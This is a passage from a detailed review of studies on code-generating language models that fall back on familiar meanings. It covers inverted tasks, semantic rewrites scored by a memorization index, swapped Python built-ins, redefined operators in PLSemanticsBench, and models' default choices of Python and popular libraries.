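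| Original task | Inverted task | Original solved | Inverted solved | Programs that attempted the inverted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether values are in ascending order | Check whether they are in descending order | 71% | 40% | 80% |
| Print values in ascending order | Print them in descending order | 54% | 35% | 95% |
| Check whether a circle lies inside a rectangle | Check whether a rectangle lies inside a circle | 22% | 0% | 40% |

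(The paper's text attributes the fall from 71% to 40% to the printing task, but its table gives it for the checking task, as here.)

The individual programs suggest that misreading explains only part of the fall. For the check on descending order, 3 of the 20 programs ignored the change and solved the original problem. Sixteen attempted the right task but only eight passed, so about eight understood the instruction and failed for some other reason, such as reading unnecessary input or printing in the wrong format. In the circle problem, two programs solved the original version. The inverted version is also harder, because the program has to check the distance of all four corners from the centre.

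Clear misreadings account for a minority of the failures, but familiarity may still have mattered because a memorised solution includes the right input and output format. A model that departs from that solution has to get these details right by itself.

Shirafuji and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms. Changing "ascending" to "increasing" raised the solve rate from 70.5% to 73.0%, not a significant change, although only two problems contained the word. The drop in the inverted problems therefore seems to come from the change of meaning rather than from an unfamiliar word. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Karmakar and colleagues changed a problem from printing the sum of a set's elements to printing the product, and Codex still printed the sum.

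Sort direction does not always affect performance. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for sorted text, not code. Both models' performance differed significantly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order for words, but not between ascending and descending order for numbers.

A grading error can hide this kind of misreading. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) took a task that sums the squares of list elements whose position divides the length of the list, and changed it to select the elements whose position does not. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the original answer is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21, and the changed answer is 9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly returned 9, while DeepSeek-14B solved the original task and returned 21. Because the test still used 21 as the correct answer, DeepSeek's program passed and Llama's failed.

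### Was the wording at fault?

When a program solves a similar problem instead of the one described, the description may be the cause. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, gave 2,268 Python and Java questions to GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and analysed programs that compiled but failed. In about 9.7% of the mistakes, the program did something completely different from what was described. They attributed 56.19% of all mistakes to misleading wording, 21.26% to poor examples in the prompt and only 5.71% to incorrect knowledge from training. Misleading function names, edge cases and the position of information in the prompt each accounted for 4 to 5%.

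The 5.71% is not an estimate of how many mistakes training frequency causes, because Chen and colleagues used "incorrect trained knowledge" only for errors in which the model confuses details of programming languages. Their example is a Python program that treats the `split` function as if it worked like Java's. An error caused by reading a phrase in its most common sense would fall under misleading wording instead.

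In Chen and colleagues' main example, the description was "Check if two words have the same characters." The model wrote a program that compared how often each character occurs in each word, which is the test for an anagram. The reference solution compares only the sets of characters, so it returns True for "aab" and "abb", while the anagram test returns False. When GPT-4 rephrased the description to "same set of unique characters", the model's new program passed every test, and the researchers concluded that the word "same" had caused the confusion.

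The original sentence is ambiguous on its own, since many people would deny that "aab" and "abb" have the same characters, and anagrams are a very familiar exercise. If we consider only that sentence, the model made a default choice and the wording is at fault. But Chen and colleagues designed their prompts to include example inputs and outputs. If one of the examples paired two words with the same letters in different numbers and gave True as the answer, it ruled out the anagram reading, so the full specification was clear and the model misread it. The wording and the model can both be at fault, because a vague sentence is easier to mistake for the familiar task, and an example may not be enough to prevent that.

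The rewording test cannot prove that the original wording was misleading. The new phrase adds information, so its success shows only that a clearer description was sufficient. Rewording can also help when nothing was wrong with the original. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), which is not specific to code, models solved 43.7 to 63.6% of problems as originally stated, and 80.0 to 86.4% when the researchers picked the best restatement of each problem after seeing the results. The restatements kept the task the same, though some of the gain comes from choosing among several attempts.

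### Code rewriting

A more controlled approach is to take a problem the model can solve and make a semantic rewrite, which changes what the problem requires while keeping most of the wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this method in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* and applied it to every problem in two benchmarks, MBPP+ (378 short Python tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use many software libraries).

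The procedure begins with the code and not with the description:

1. GPT-5 changes one element of the logic in the reference solution, for example "largest" to "smallest". The inputs stay the same.
2. GPT-5 writes a new description that matches the changed code and stays as close as possible to the old wording.
3. GPT-5 checks that the new description fits the new code and that the task is about as hard as before.
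4. The researchers run the new solution against new tests. For MBPP+, they keep the old test inputs and compute the expected outputs with the changed solution.
5. Four experienced programmers review every pair and return rejected ones for another attempt.

The reviewers judged 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be similar in difficulty to the originals. The rest were almost evenly split between harder and easier.

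Zhang and colleagues use "harmful memorization" for the case in which a model solves the original, fails the rewrite and produces code that resembles the old solution. Their Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) combines two measurements. One is similarity. For each rewritten task, they compare the model's program with the original reference solution in two ways, by the overlap of the programs' structures and by the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other. Each score lies between 0 and 1. They average the two scores, and then average over all rewritten tasks to get Sim. The other measurement is the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

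RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

HMI = Sim × RAD

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 30.79% of the original BigCodeBench tasks, or 351 of 1,140. Its relative drop was 44.44%, which means that it solved 195 of the rewritten tasks. Its mean similarity to the old solutions was 0.2132, so

HMI = 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947.

Because the index multiplies similarity by drop, it is high only if both are high. But both are averages, so the index does not show whether the failing programs are the similar ones. Suppose a model solves ten original tasks but only five of their rewrites. If the five failing programs each have a similarity of 0.4 to the old solution and the five passing ones have a similarity of 0, then Sim is 0.2, RAD is 0.5 and the index is 0.10. The index is also 0.10 if the passing programs have the 0.4 and the failing ones the 0, but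 only the first case fits the definition of harmful memorization. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute a version for individual tasks. It averages over the tasks that the model originally solved, counting the similarity of each failing program and zero for each passing one. This version gives 0.20 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The version for individual tasks still has another weakness. The correct solution to a rewritten task differs from the old solution in just one element, so a program that attempts the new task but has an ordinary bug will also resemble the old solution. A more direct check would be to run the failing programs on the original task's tests and count how many pass.

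### Results by model size and type of edit

The table gives the index for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models as released. The "Instruct" models are general-purpose and the "Coder" models had extra training on code. Size is the number of parameters in billions.

| Size | Instruct, MBPP+ | Coder, MBPP+ | Instruct, BigCodeBench | Coder, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0722 | 0.0615 | too few solved | 0.1778 |
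| 1.5 | 0.0600 | 0.0500 | 0.1444 | 0.1630 |
| 3 | 0.0185 | 0.0328 | 0.1403 | 0.1630 |
| 7 | 0.0240 | 0.0373 | 0.1296 | 0.1477 |
| 14 | 0.0113 | 0.0313 | 0.0841 | 0.1237 |
| 32 | 0.0000 | 0.0354 | 0.1143 | 0.1178 |

On the short MBPP+ tasks, the problem disappears in the largest Instruct model, which solved slightly more rewritten tasks (77.3%) than original ones (75.1%). The problem remains on BigCodeBench, where the same model solved 44.0% of the originals and 27.0% of the rewrites. Meta's Llama models show the same contrast. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.0000 on MBPP+ and 0.0884 on BigCodeBench, and the newer Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.0082 and 0.0932.

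Larger models did not reuse less code. In the Qwen family, similarity to the old solution often stayed high or rose with model size, while the accuracy drop shrank. Most of this reuse is harmless, since a program for a slightly different task should look much like the old one. Similarity alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the error.

The type of edit also matters. On MBPP+, the highest scores came from changing constraints, such as a loop's step or limit, and from changing how the program prepares its data. Replacing one function with another, such as a sum with a maximum, had much less effect. Reversals, such as largest to smallest or ascending to descending order, mainly affected the smallest models, although the largest Coder model still scored 0.0356 on them. The 14-billion-parameter Instruct model solved 72.1% of the original problems in this group and 80.9% of the reversed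 versions.

On BigCodeBench, by contrast, the same model solved 44% of the originals (22 of 50) and 28% of the reversals (14 of 50). The sample is small, but the gap suggests that a model can follow a reversed instruction in a short exercise and fail to follow it in a longer one. Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for changes in the order of operations, the edit type closest to the sum-of-squares confusion, because one benchmark had only 12 such tasks and the other had 20.

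Some of the tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct failed look simple. It could find the k largest numbers in a list but failed when asked for the k smallest. It could also compute decagonal numbers (4n² − 3n) but failed on dodecagonal numbers (5n² − 4n). These are two of ten failures that Zhang and colleagues drew at random.

### Does rewording alone cause the drop?

The new descriptions came from GPT-5, and models can be sensitive to style, so the drop might have come from the way GPT-5 writes. To check, Zhang and colleagues had the same model reword each original description without changing the task, the reference solution or the tests. These are the mean relative accuracy drops for the Qwen-2.5 Instruct models:

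| Benchmark | Same task, reworded | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |

On BigCodeBench, changing the task reduced accuracy over eight times as much as rewording it did, which is the study's best evidence that the change of meaning matters. But the control is imperfect, because the changed tasks needed newly written tests while the reworded tasks kept the old ones. If some of the new tests are stricter, or depend on details missing from the description, they account for part of the 0.459 drop in accuracy.

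The control also cannot show why a changed task is harder. Zhang and colleagues warn that their index does not establish whether an original task or its solution was in a model's training data, and that a model might simply be bad at adapting to changed tasks. The original scores may also be inflated. A model that has memorised the answers to a public benchmark may still recall them when a task is reworded, but it has to solve a changed task without them. It would then score lower on the changed task even if it never wrote the old solution.

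Other work suggests that memorisation doesn't explain everything. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tested 8 open code models on 19 benchmarks by altering the inputs and measuring how much performance depended on the inputs' exact form. This dependence was low for summarising code and higher for generating tests. The paper suggests that on some well-known datasets the models may be generalising, not merely memorising.

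Rewording can also lower performance on larger tasks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) applied changes that preserve meaning to problems from real software projects. Coding agents, which are models that edit and run code over many steps, then resolved fewer issues in 13 of 16 combinations of model, software and benchmark. An evaluation that gives such agents changed tasks would therefore need its own control.

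The models in the code-rewriting study date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no comparable results for the frontier models of 2026. In one relevant result from Liang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B always followed whichever of two rules the prompt stated in words. But their tasks were short, and the code-rewriting results suggest that the error lasts longest in tasks with many requirements.

### Telling textual from algorithmic similarity

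If models choose a solution by matching words, they should also have trouble recognising which problems have the same solution. To test this, Li and Mooney built AlgoSimBench, a set of 402 multiple-choice questions made from 903 contest problems that human experts had labelled with the specific techniques needed to solve them. Each question presents a reference problem and four others. The right option has exactly the same technique labels as the reference but very different wording. The three wrong options share none of those labels but are worded more like the reference.

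In one question, the reference problem is to find the smallest and largest number of houses that friends living along a number line can occupy if each may move one step. One wrong option also has friends standing along a straight road, but the task is to find the shortest time in which they can all meet. The right option is about cats that alter coloured ribbons, but it can be solved with a strategy similar to the one for the reference problem.

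Random guessing would score 25%. Programs that choose the option with the most similar text scored between 6.7% and 21.6%, which confirms that the wording favors wrong answers. The 12 language models tested, all now old, averaged 45.1%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 23.9%, GPT-4o 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44.2%, DeepSeek-R1 63.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini 65.9%, the highest score. The last two are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

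These scores are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a model just matches words. Such a model would score below chance, and no model scored clearly below chance. When Li and Mooney had the models first summarise each problem without its story, their average score did not improve (44.2%). They take this as a sign that good models can already ignore surface details. The models seem to lack knowledge of how each problem would be solved, which the description does not reveal.

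Their remedy supports this. They had each model attempt every problem and then compare the attempts instead of the descriptions. Average accuracy rose to 54.8% with solutions in English and 53.4% with solutions in code. Even bad attempts helped Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 1.8% of the problems but improved from 25.8% to 31.3% by comparing its own programs. When the models compared correct solutions written by people, the average was 59.7%.

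Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a much wider gap between the two kinds of solution, scoring 53.0% with its own programs and 70.5% with correct ones. Li and Mooney infer that when it failed to solve a problem, it often had not found the right technique. This could be the same error as in the digits problem, applying a familiar method to a task that needs a different one. But the benchmark records only which option a model picked, so the results don't show whether the model defaulted to a common solution or had no method for solving the problem.

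## Reading names and operators by their usual meaning

The code-rewriting study could not rule out that a changed task was harder than the original or that its new description was incomplete. Redefining a symbol largely avoids these problems. If a prompt defines `+` as subtraction, the instruction is exact, the code looks familiar, and subtracting is about as easy as adding. It is also safe to assume, without counting, that `+` hardly ever means subtraction in a pretraining corpus. The remaining checks are whether the model's answer follows the usual meaning and whether the model can apply unfamiliar rules at all.

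### Two Python functions trade names

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, turned this into a test. Their introductory example begins like this:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length of its input and `len` displays it, so the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`. If x is "abc", the familiar version, `print(len(x))`, displays "abc" instead of 3 and then stops with an error because it tries to take the length of `None`.

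For the full test, the researchers downloaded 559 Python projects from GitHub in December 2022 and picked 1,000 functions at random. Each function had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. Above each one, the researchers added a line that swapped two of those built-ins. This made the function's original body incorrect, and the correct answer was the same body with the two names exchanged. Instead of having the models write code, the researchers computed the probability each model assigned to each body, given the swap line and the description.

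Every model, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, always assigned the wrong body a higher probability than the right one. Accuracy was therefore zero at every size, so the sizes are compared by a finer measure, the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the right body's share of the probability, after the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A share of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and a share of 1% gives 4.6. When a larger model did worse on this test, it gave the same wrong answer a larger share.

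The table gives the correlation between model size and loss, both on logarithmic scales. A correlation near 1 means that larger models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

| Model family | Sizes tested | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 4 | 0.94 |
| OPT | 6 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages | 4 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | 4 | 0.10 |
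| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Codex | 2 | −1.00 |

The first three families were trained mainly on ordinary text, and in all three the larger models did worse. The code models showed no clear trend. The Codex figure is uninformative because it comes from only two points, which always lie on a line. The other families are small samples too. The four GPT-3 models got steadily worse with size, but four scores unrelated to size would fall in that order one time in 24.

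Two side results are consistent with the preference growing with exposure, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not count how often any of the names occur. CodeGen models trained further on a large amount of ordinary Python, in which `len` and `print` keep their usual meanings, did worse than the models they started from. The researchers also swapped functions from the projects themselves or from outside libraries, whose names are less standard than those of built-ins. The four GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, but less strongly.

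The design has one weakness that could exaggerate the effect. The wrong body is real code from a public GitHub project with at least 100 stars, so a model may have seen it in training, whereas the right body did not exist before the experiment. A model that recognised the original function would prefer it, regardless of what the model had learned about `len` in general. If larger models recall more of their training text, this could also produce the trend with model size.

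The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models of early 2023, so they showed the models both programs, in both orders, and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two Claude models chose the right program 10 to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so something in the programs consistently led these models to choose the wrong one.

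In manual conversations, GPT-3.5 correctly explained what the swap line does but kept defending `print(len(x))`. GPT-4 made the same mistake at first. The paper counts both conversations as failures, but GPT-4's last answer in the transcript, after three follow-up questions, is `len(print(x))`.

### Swapped operators against unfamiliar symbols

A model could fail the Python test because it handles any strange instruction badly, rather than because it reads names by their usual meaning. To separate these explanations, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares familiar symbols that have new meanings with symbols that have no familiar meaning. The researchers presented their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, at the machine-learning conference ICML.

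The benchmark uses a small language that looks like C and has whole numbers, assignments, if-else branches, while loops and a few commands for leaving a loop or stopping. The prompt contains the language's grammar, complete formal rules for what each construct does, and a program. In the main task, the model must give the final value of every variable.

The rules come in two styles. The small-step version has 78 rules, each describing one tiny step. Addition takes three rules, one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side, and one to add the two values. The other version uses the K framework, a system for defining programming languages, and needs only 36 rules because each covers more, so addition takes one rule instead of three.

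Thimmaiah and colleagues then changed the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, pairs of operators trade meanings, for example `+` with `-`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". In the new-symbol version, characters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models will rarely have met, replace all the operators and keywords. A constructed example:

```c
int a; int b; int c;
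a = 10;
b = 3;
c = (a + b);
```

Under the usual rules, c ends as 13, but under the swapped rules it ends as 7. The new-symbol version would replace `+` with an unfamiliar character that the rules define as addition, so c would again be 13.

The researchers first checked whether the models could read the notation. They gave the models a formal rule and five plain-English descriptions, or one description and five rules, and asked for the match. Many of the wrong options came from the same construct as the right one, such as a different step of addition. Most models scored close to 100% on all versions of the rules. Two older ones, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, reached only about 80 to 90% when they had to find the small-step rule for a description. Reading one rule is easier than applying dozens together, but the check makes it unlikely that the models failed because they could not understand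 the formulas.

These results are for the reasoning models under small-step rules, on 162 short human-written programs (median length 19 lines). The DS models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further to reason.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
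| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| DS-Llama 70B | 89% | 2% | 59% |
| DS-Qwen 14B | 58% | 2% | 29% |

### Why swapping does more damage

The swapped and new-symbol rules are equally explicit, and a model has to work from the prompt in both cases. The new symbols are less familiar, since they replace even words such as `while`, yet DS-Qwen 32B lost 18 points with them and 92 with the swap. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the whole problem. The model had learned a meaning for `+` but none for a Caucasian Albanian letter, so in the odds calculation only the swapped operator starts with large prior odds against its new definition.

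The new symbols also provide a version of the task without the familiar cue, which the digits problem lacked. DS-Qwen 32B could follow the supplied rules on most of these programs when the operators had no other meaning already. This evidence comes closer to meeting all four conditions for a frequency-driven misreading than any of the studies of whole problems.

Models split rare characters into several tokens, but this does not explain GPT-4o-mini's difficulty with the new symbols. When the researchers replaced those symbols with ones that the model reads as single tokens, its accuracy under small-step rules went from 8.4% to 7.0%, though it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

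The comparison between the two versions is still imperfect. A model may guess what a new symbol means from its position, since a loop counter usually goes up by one, so some of the success with new symbols may not come from following the rules. Swapping meanings can also confuse a model that translates the program into ordinary notation as it works, because `+` will sometimes have the old meaning and sometimes the new one in the text it produces, and it can lose track of which one applies.

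The style of the rules also affects accuracy, which the usual meaning of an operator cannot explain. On the same programs with swapped operators, QwQ 32B solved 7% under small-step rules and 71% under K rules, while o3-mini did better under small-step rules (63%) than under K rules (41%). The way a prompt presents a new definition can evidently matter as much as the strength of the model's bias toward the old one.

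### Working step by step

The benchmark also includes four models without special training in reasoning: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran each model once told to give only the answer and once told to explain its reasoning first. The table gives the range across the four models under small-step rules.

| Version of the rules | Answer only | Step by step |
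|---|---|---|
| Usual meanings | 24–33% | 65–77% |
| New symbols | 8–19% | 27–48% |
| Swapped operators | 4–6% | 2–4% |

Writing out the steps made all four models much better at executing ordinary programs but slightly worse at executing programs with swapped operators. The wrong answers cannot be identified from accuracy alone, but better execution should have reduced ordinary slips. The models more likely carried out the programs carefully using each operator's usual meaning. Some of the few programs they got right may end with the same values under either reading, as the example above would if b were 0.

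### Longer programs

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems almost immune on the short programs in the table, but not on longer ones. The researchers built a harder set with a fuzzer, a tool that writes random valid programs, and the median length was 794 lines. Under K rules, Gemini's accuracy on this set was 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators.

The number of steps doesn't seem to explain the drop on the random programs, even though a single slip can spoil the final values. The benchmark also includes contest solutions that a model translated into the small language. These programs execute almost as many steps (a median of 180, compared with 190 for the random ones), but Gemini's score on them fell only from 94% to 85% when the operators were swapped. The random programs differ mainly in how much code there is to read and how deeply it is nested. The translated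 programs have a median of 106 lines. The code-rewriting study found a similar contrast between short and long tasks.

### Will the program run?

A follow-up from the same group found the opposite order of difficulty. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a task with a much shorter answer, which was to say whether a program runs to the end and, if not, which rule it violates. They took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. Each copy had a different error: a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or an undeclared variable. They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Qwen and Ministral 3 families.

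On the programs written by people, the median accuracy loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols. The choice of errors explains much of this difference, so it is weaker evidence against the role of learned meanings than it appears. The swap leaves remainder, `break` and `continue` unchanged, so a model that ignored the swapped rules could still notice a `break` outside a loop. The new symbols replace the signs that decide the answer, so the model has to look up their meanings.

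Models became worse at spotting division by zero under the swapped rules, which Marinov and colleagues take as a sign of bias towards standard division.

The order of difficulty also differs between models. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the three strongest, scored 98% with the usual meanings under small-step rules, 71% with swapped operators and 88% with new symbols. Ministral 3 14B, with step-by-step prompting, scored 99%, 78% and 89%. Valid programs and the five kinds of faulty program each make up a sixth of the test, so complete failure on one kind would lower a model's score by 17 points. Division by zero alone could therefore account for most of the points these two models lost when operators were swapped.

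The order also changes within PLSemanticsBench when the task changes. In one task, the model lists the rules that apply to a short piece of code, without tracking changing values. Under K rules, QwQ 32B scored 92% on this task with the usual meanings, 85% with swapped operators and 76% with new symbols. Learned meanings seem to do more harm when a model has to compute with an operator repeatedly than when it only has to find the right entry in a list.

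### From predicting programs to writing them

Both of these recent studies ask models to predict what a program will do, whereas a code-generating model has to write one, so the error rates should not carry over directly. To predict the final values, a model must apply the new meaning at every step, and one lapse is enough to fail. Writing `len(print(x))` requires getting only two names right, and a code-generating model may also be able to avoid the redefined names.

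Specifications for real code are also usually simpler, and few users supply 78 formal rules. On short tasks in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B always followed a single rule stated in words.

The finding that models can follow a meaning learned in training over a clear definition in the prompt does carry over to writing code. The 2023 experiment with `len` and `print` shows this, although it measured which of two finished code bodies the models preferred, and those models are now very old. Writing code also involves prediction, because a model that edits a project has to work out what the existing code does. If it reads a redefined operator in the usual way, it may "fix" a line that was correct.

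Such definitions occur in practice. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that Python, C++, Scala and other languages let programmers give operators new meanings, and show a Python class for which 10 + 3 gives 7. When a popular library redefines an operator, a model has probably seen many examples of it. The model has no such examples for a redefinition in a company's private code, so that case is closer to the benchmark's swapped rules.

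Names of variables and functions can mislead models too, as Jones and Steinhardt showed for Codex. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, by renaming variables and functions throughout a program without changing what it does. The new names were first placeholders such as `var0`, and then misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse with the placeholders and worse still with the misleading names, and their outputs often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested.

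In one of their tasks, Shen and colleagues do have the model write code, by completing a HumanEval function from its first lines. But they left the problem description out of the prompt, so the names were among the few clues to the function's purpose. A model that follows the names is therefore using them as a default. In a separate test, the names mattered less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer.

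### Do larger models do worse?

The idea that this error gets worse with model size comes from tests of models from 2022 and 2023. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models perform worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winners, Redefine, has 1,244 questions that give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. One question redefines π as 462, which makes its first digit 4. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended answer on every question in a sample, so the instructions were not obscure.

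McKenzie and colleagues explain the result by a "strong prior". Larger models have learned more from their training text and seem to rely on it more, so the prompt influences them less. But they warn against assuming the trend continues in larger models. When researchers tested Google's larger PaLM models on the winning tasks, performance on several of the tasks fell as model size increased, then rose again.

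The later studies of code also show no general decline as models get larger. In the executability study, the Ministral 3 models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 47%, 66% and 75% with swapped operators, and 14%, 24% and 32% with new symbols. Both sets of scores are for human-written programs under K rules, without step-by-step prompting.

In PLSemanticsBench, the results for two DS-Qwen models look like inverse scaling if only the accuracy lost from swapping operators is reported. Under small-step rules, that loss grew from 56 points for the 14B model to 92 points for the 32B model. However, the larger model was no worse at following the swap, with 3% accuracy compared with 2% for the smaller one. The loss grew because accuracy with the usual meanings rose from 58% to 95%.

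*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) repeats the Redefine questions with current models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. The original failure has therefore almost disappeared in at least one current model family, but not in every current model. These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ from those of 2023 in their data and post-training. The questions are also short and involve no code. There seem to be no published results for the newest models on swapped operators, and the most recent models in PLSemanticsBench, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

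The learned meanings have not weakened much. When Wu and Xiao removed the definitions from the Redefine questions, both GPT models correctly used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. In a second test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked about the terms without defining them. GPT-6-astra again did worse on common words with a special local meaning, where it got 36.5% of questions wrong, than on invented words, where it got 12.7% wrong. It got 4.2% wrong when words had their ordinary sense.

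A model that hasn't been shown the definition uses the usual meaning by default, which is not a misreading. This can happen when a coding tool shows the model only part of a project. If the line that redefines `len` is in a file the model never receives, even a model that follows every definition it is given will write `print(len(x))`.

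## Popular languages, libraries and outdated interfaces

A prompt can leave the choice of language or library open, imply a requirement that some tools meet better than others, or name the tool. If the choice is open, a model that picks a popular tool is only using a default. If the prompt names one tool and the model uses another, the model has misread the request. If the prompt only implies a requirement, anyone who calls the choice of a popular tool a misreading has to argue that the tool cannot meet that requirement.

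### When the choice is open

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-Coder. The library experiment used 525 BigCodeBench Python tasks whose descriptions do not name a library used in the reference solution. Each model answered each task three times.

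For 305 of the tasks, the reference solution does not use NumPy, a library for numerical computing. In 192 of these tasks, at least one of the 24 answers from all the models combined imported it anyway. The count is lower for any single model. The number of tasks where at least one of a model's three answers imported NumPy ranged from 76 for DeepSeek-LLM to 165 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These imports are not errors, because a reference solution is only one of many correct answers and the prompt required at least one external library. One task is to compute the means of some lists of random integers, which Python can do without an external library, but NumPy is the obvious choice when one is required. Twist and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder without that requirement, and the most common libraries appeared about as often. Imports fell noticeably only when the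 prompt limited the models to Python's standard library "unless strictly necessary". The imports that remained come closest to misreadings, although what counts as strictly necessary is a matter of judgement.

The models also preferred older libraries to newer ones with similar functions. They used pandas, released in 2010, for 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, released in 2020. When asked to start a web server project in Python, they chose Flask in 88% of responses and FastAPI in 9%. Early evidence cited by Twist and colleagues suggests that coding agents use a wider range of libraries in established projects.

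Models default to Python when the prompt names no language. On six sets of such tasks, each model used Python for 90 to 97% of the tasks. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, found a similar pattern on contest problems. Nine of their ten models wrote Python at least 97% of the time, while Mistral-7B-Instruct did so 67% of the time and otherwise mostly wrote C++. They count answers in other languages as confusion, although the prompts named no language.

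Python may also be what most users want. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found 60,451 Python snippets in real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, over three times as many as for Java, the next most common language. The count does not separate users who asked for Python from those who received it without asking.

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on GitHub fully explains the preference for it, because Python only recently became the most used language there. They suspect that developers favour Python when assembling training data or during post-training.

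### When the prompt implies a requirement

Twist and colleagues also wrote five project descriptions for which they considered Python a poor choice: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a cross-platform graphical application, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a system-level command-line program. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No response used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

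Choosing Python is a misreading only if the project description rules it out, and none clearly does. No description includes a limit such as a maximum delay, and in every case the model only has to write initial code, which could be a prototype. The description of the graphical application doesn't mention speed. The parallel-processing library is a better candidate for a misreading, because standard Python normally runs only one thread of Python code at a time. But a Python library can run tasks in parallel as separate processes. The absence of Rust is even weaker evidence of misreading, since C++ would also suit most of these projects.

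The models' own recommendations make a better case that Python was a poor fit. Twist and colleagues asked each model to list the best languages for the same projects, in order. These are the results for the trading platform:

| Model | Language ranked first | Language used most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | C++ | Python (100%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | C++ | Python (96%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | C++ | Java (63%) |
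| Claude 3.5 Haiku | C++ | Python (100%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rust | Python (100%) |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | C++ | Python (100%) |
| DeepSeek-LLM | C++ | Python (100%) |
| Mistral-7B | C++ | Python (53%) |

The language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Asking one of these models which language is best was therefore a poor way to predict which language it would use.

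Twist and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. None of the 40 comparisons for languages was statistically significant, and only 9 of the 40 for libraries were. This measure exaggerates the inconsistency. For a database project, every model ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of responses, yet none of the correlations for that project was significant. When a model nearly always uses one language or library, the others tie for last place, which leaves little variation in the rankings to correlate.

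The gap could arise because a request for code resembles tutorials and exercises, many of which use Python, while a request to rank languages resembles online discussions that compare them. A follow-up experiment is consistent with this explanation. Twist and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to reason about the choice of language, double-check it or list the best languages before writing code. The top-ranked language was then the most used in 23 of 30 comparisons, up from 3 of 10 with the plain request. For the trading platform, listing languages first changed GPT-4o-mini's choice from Python every time to C++ every time.

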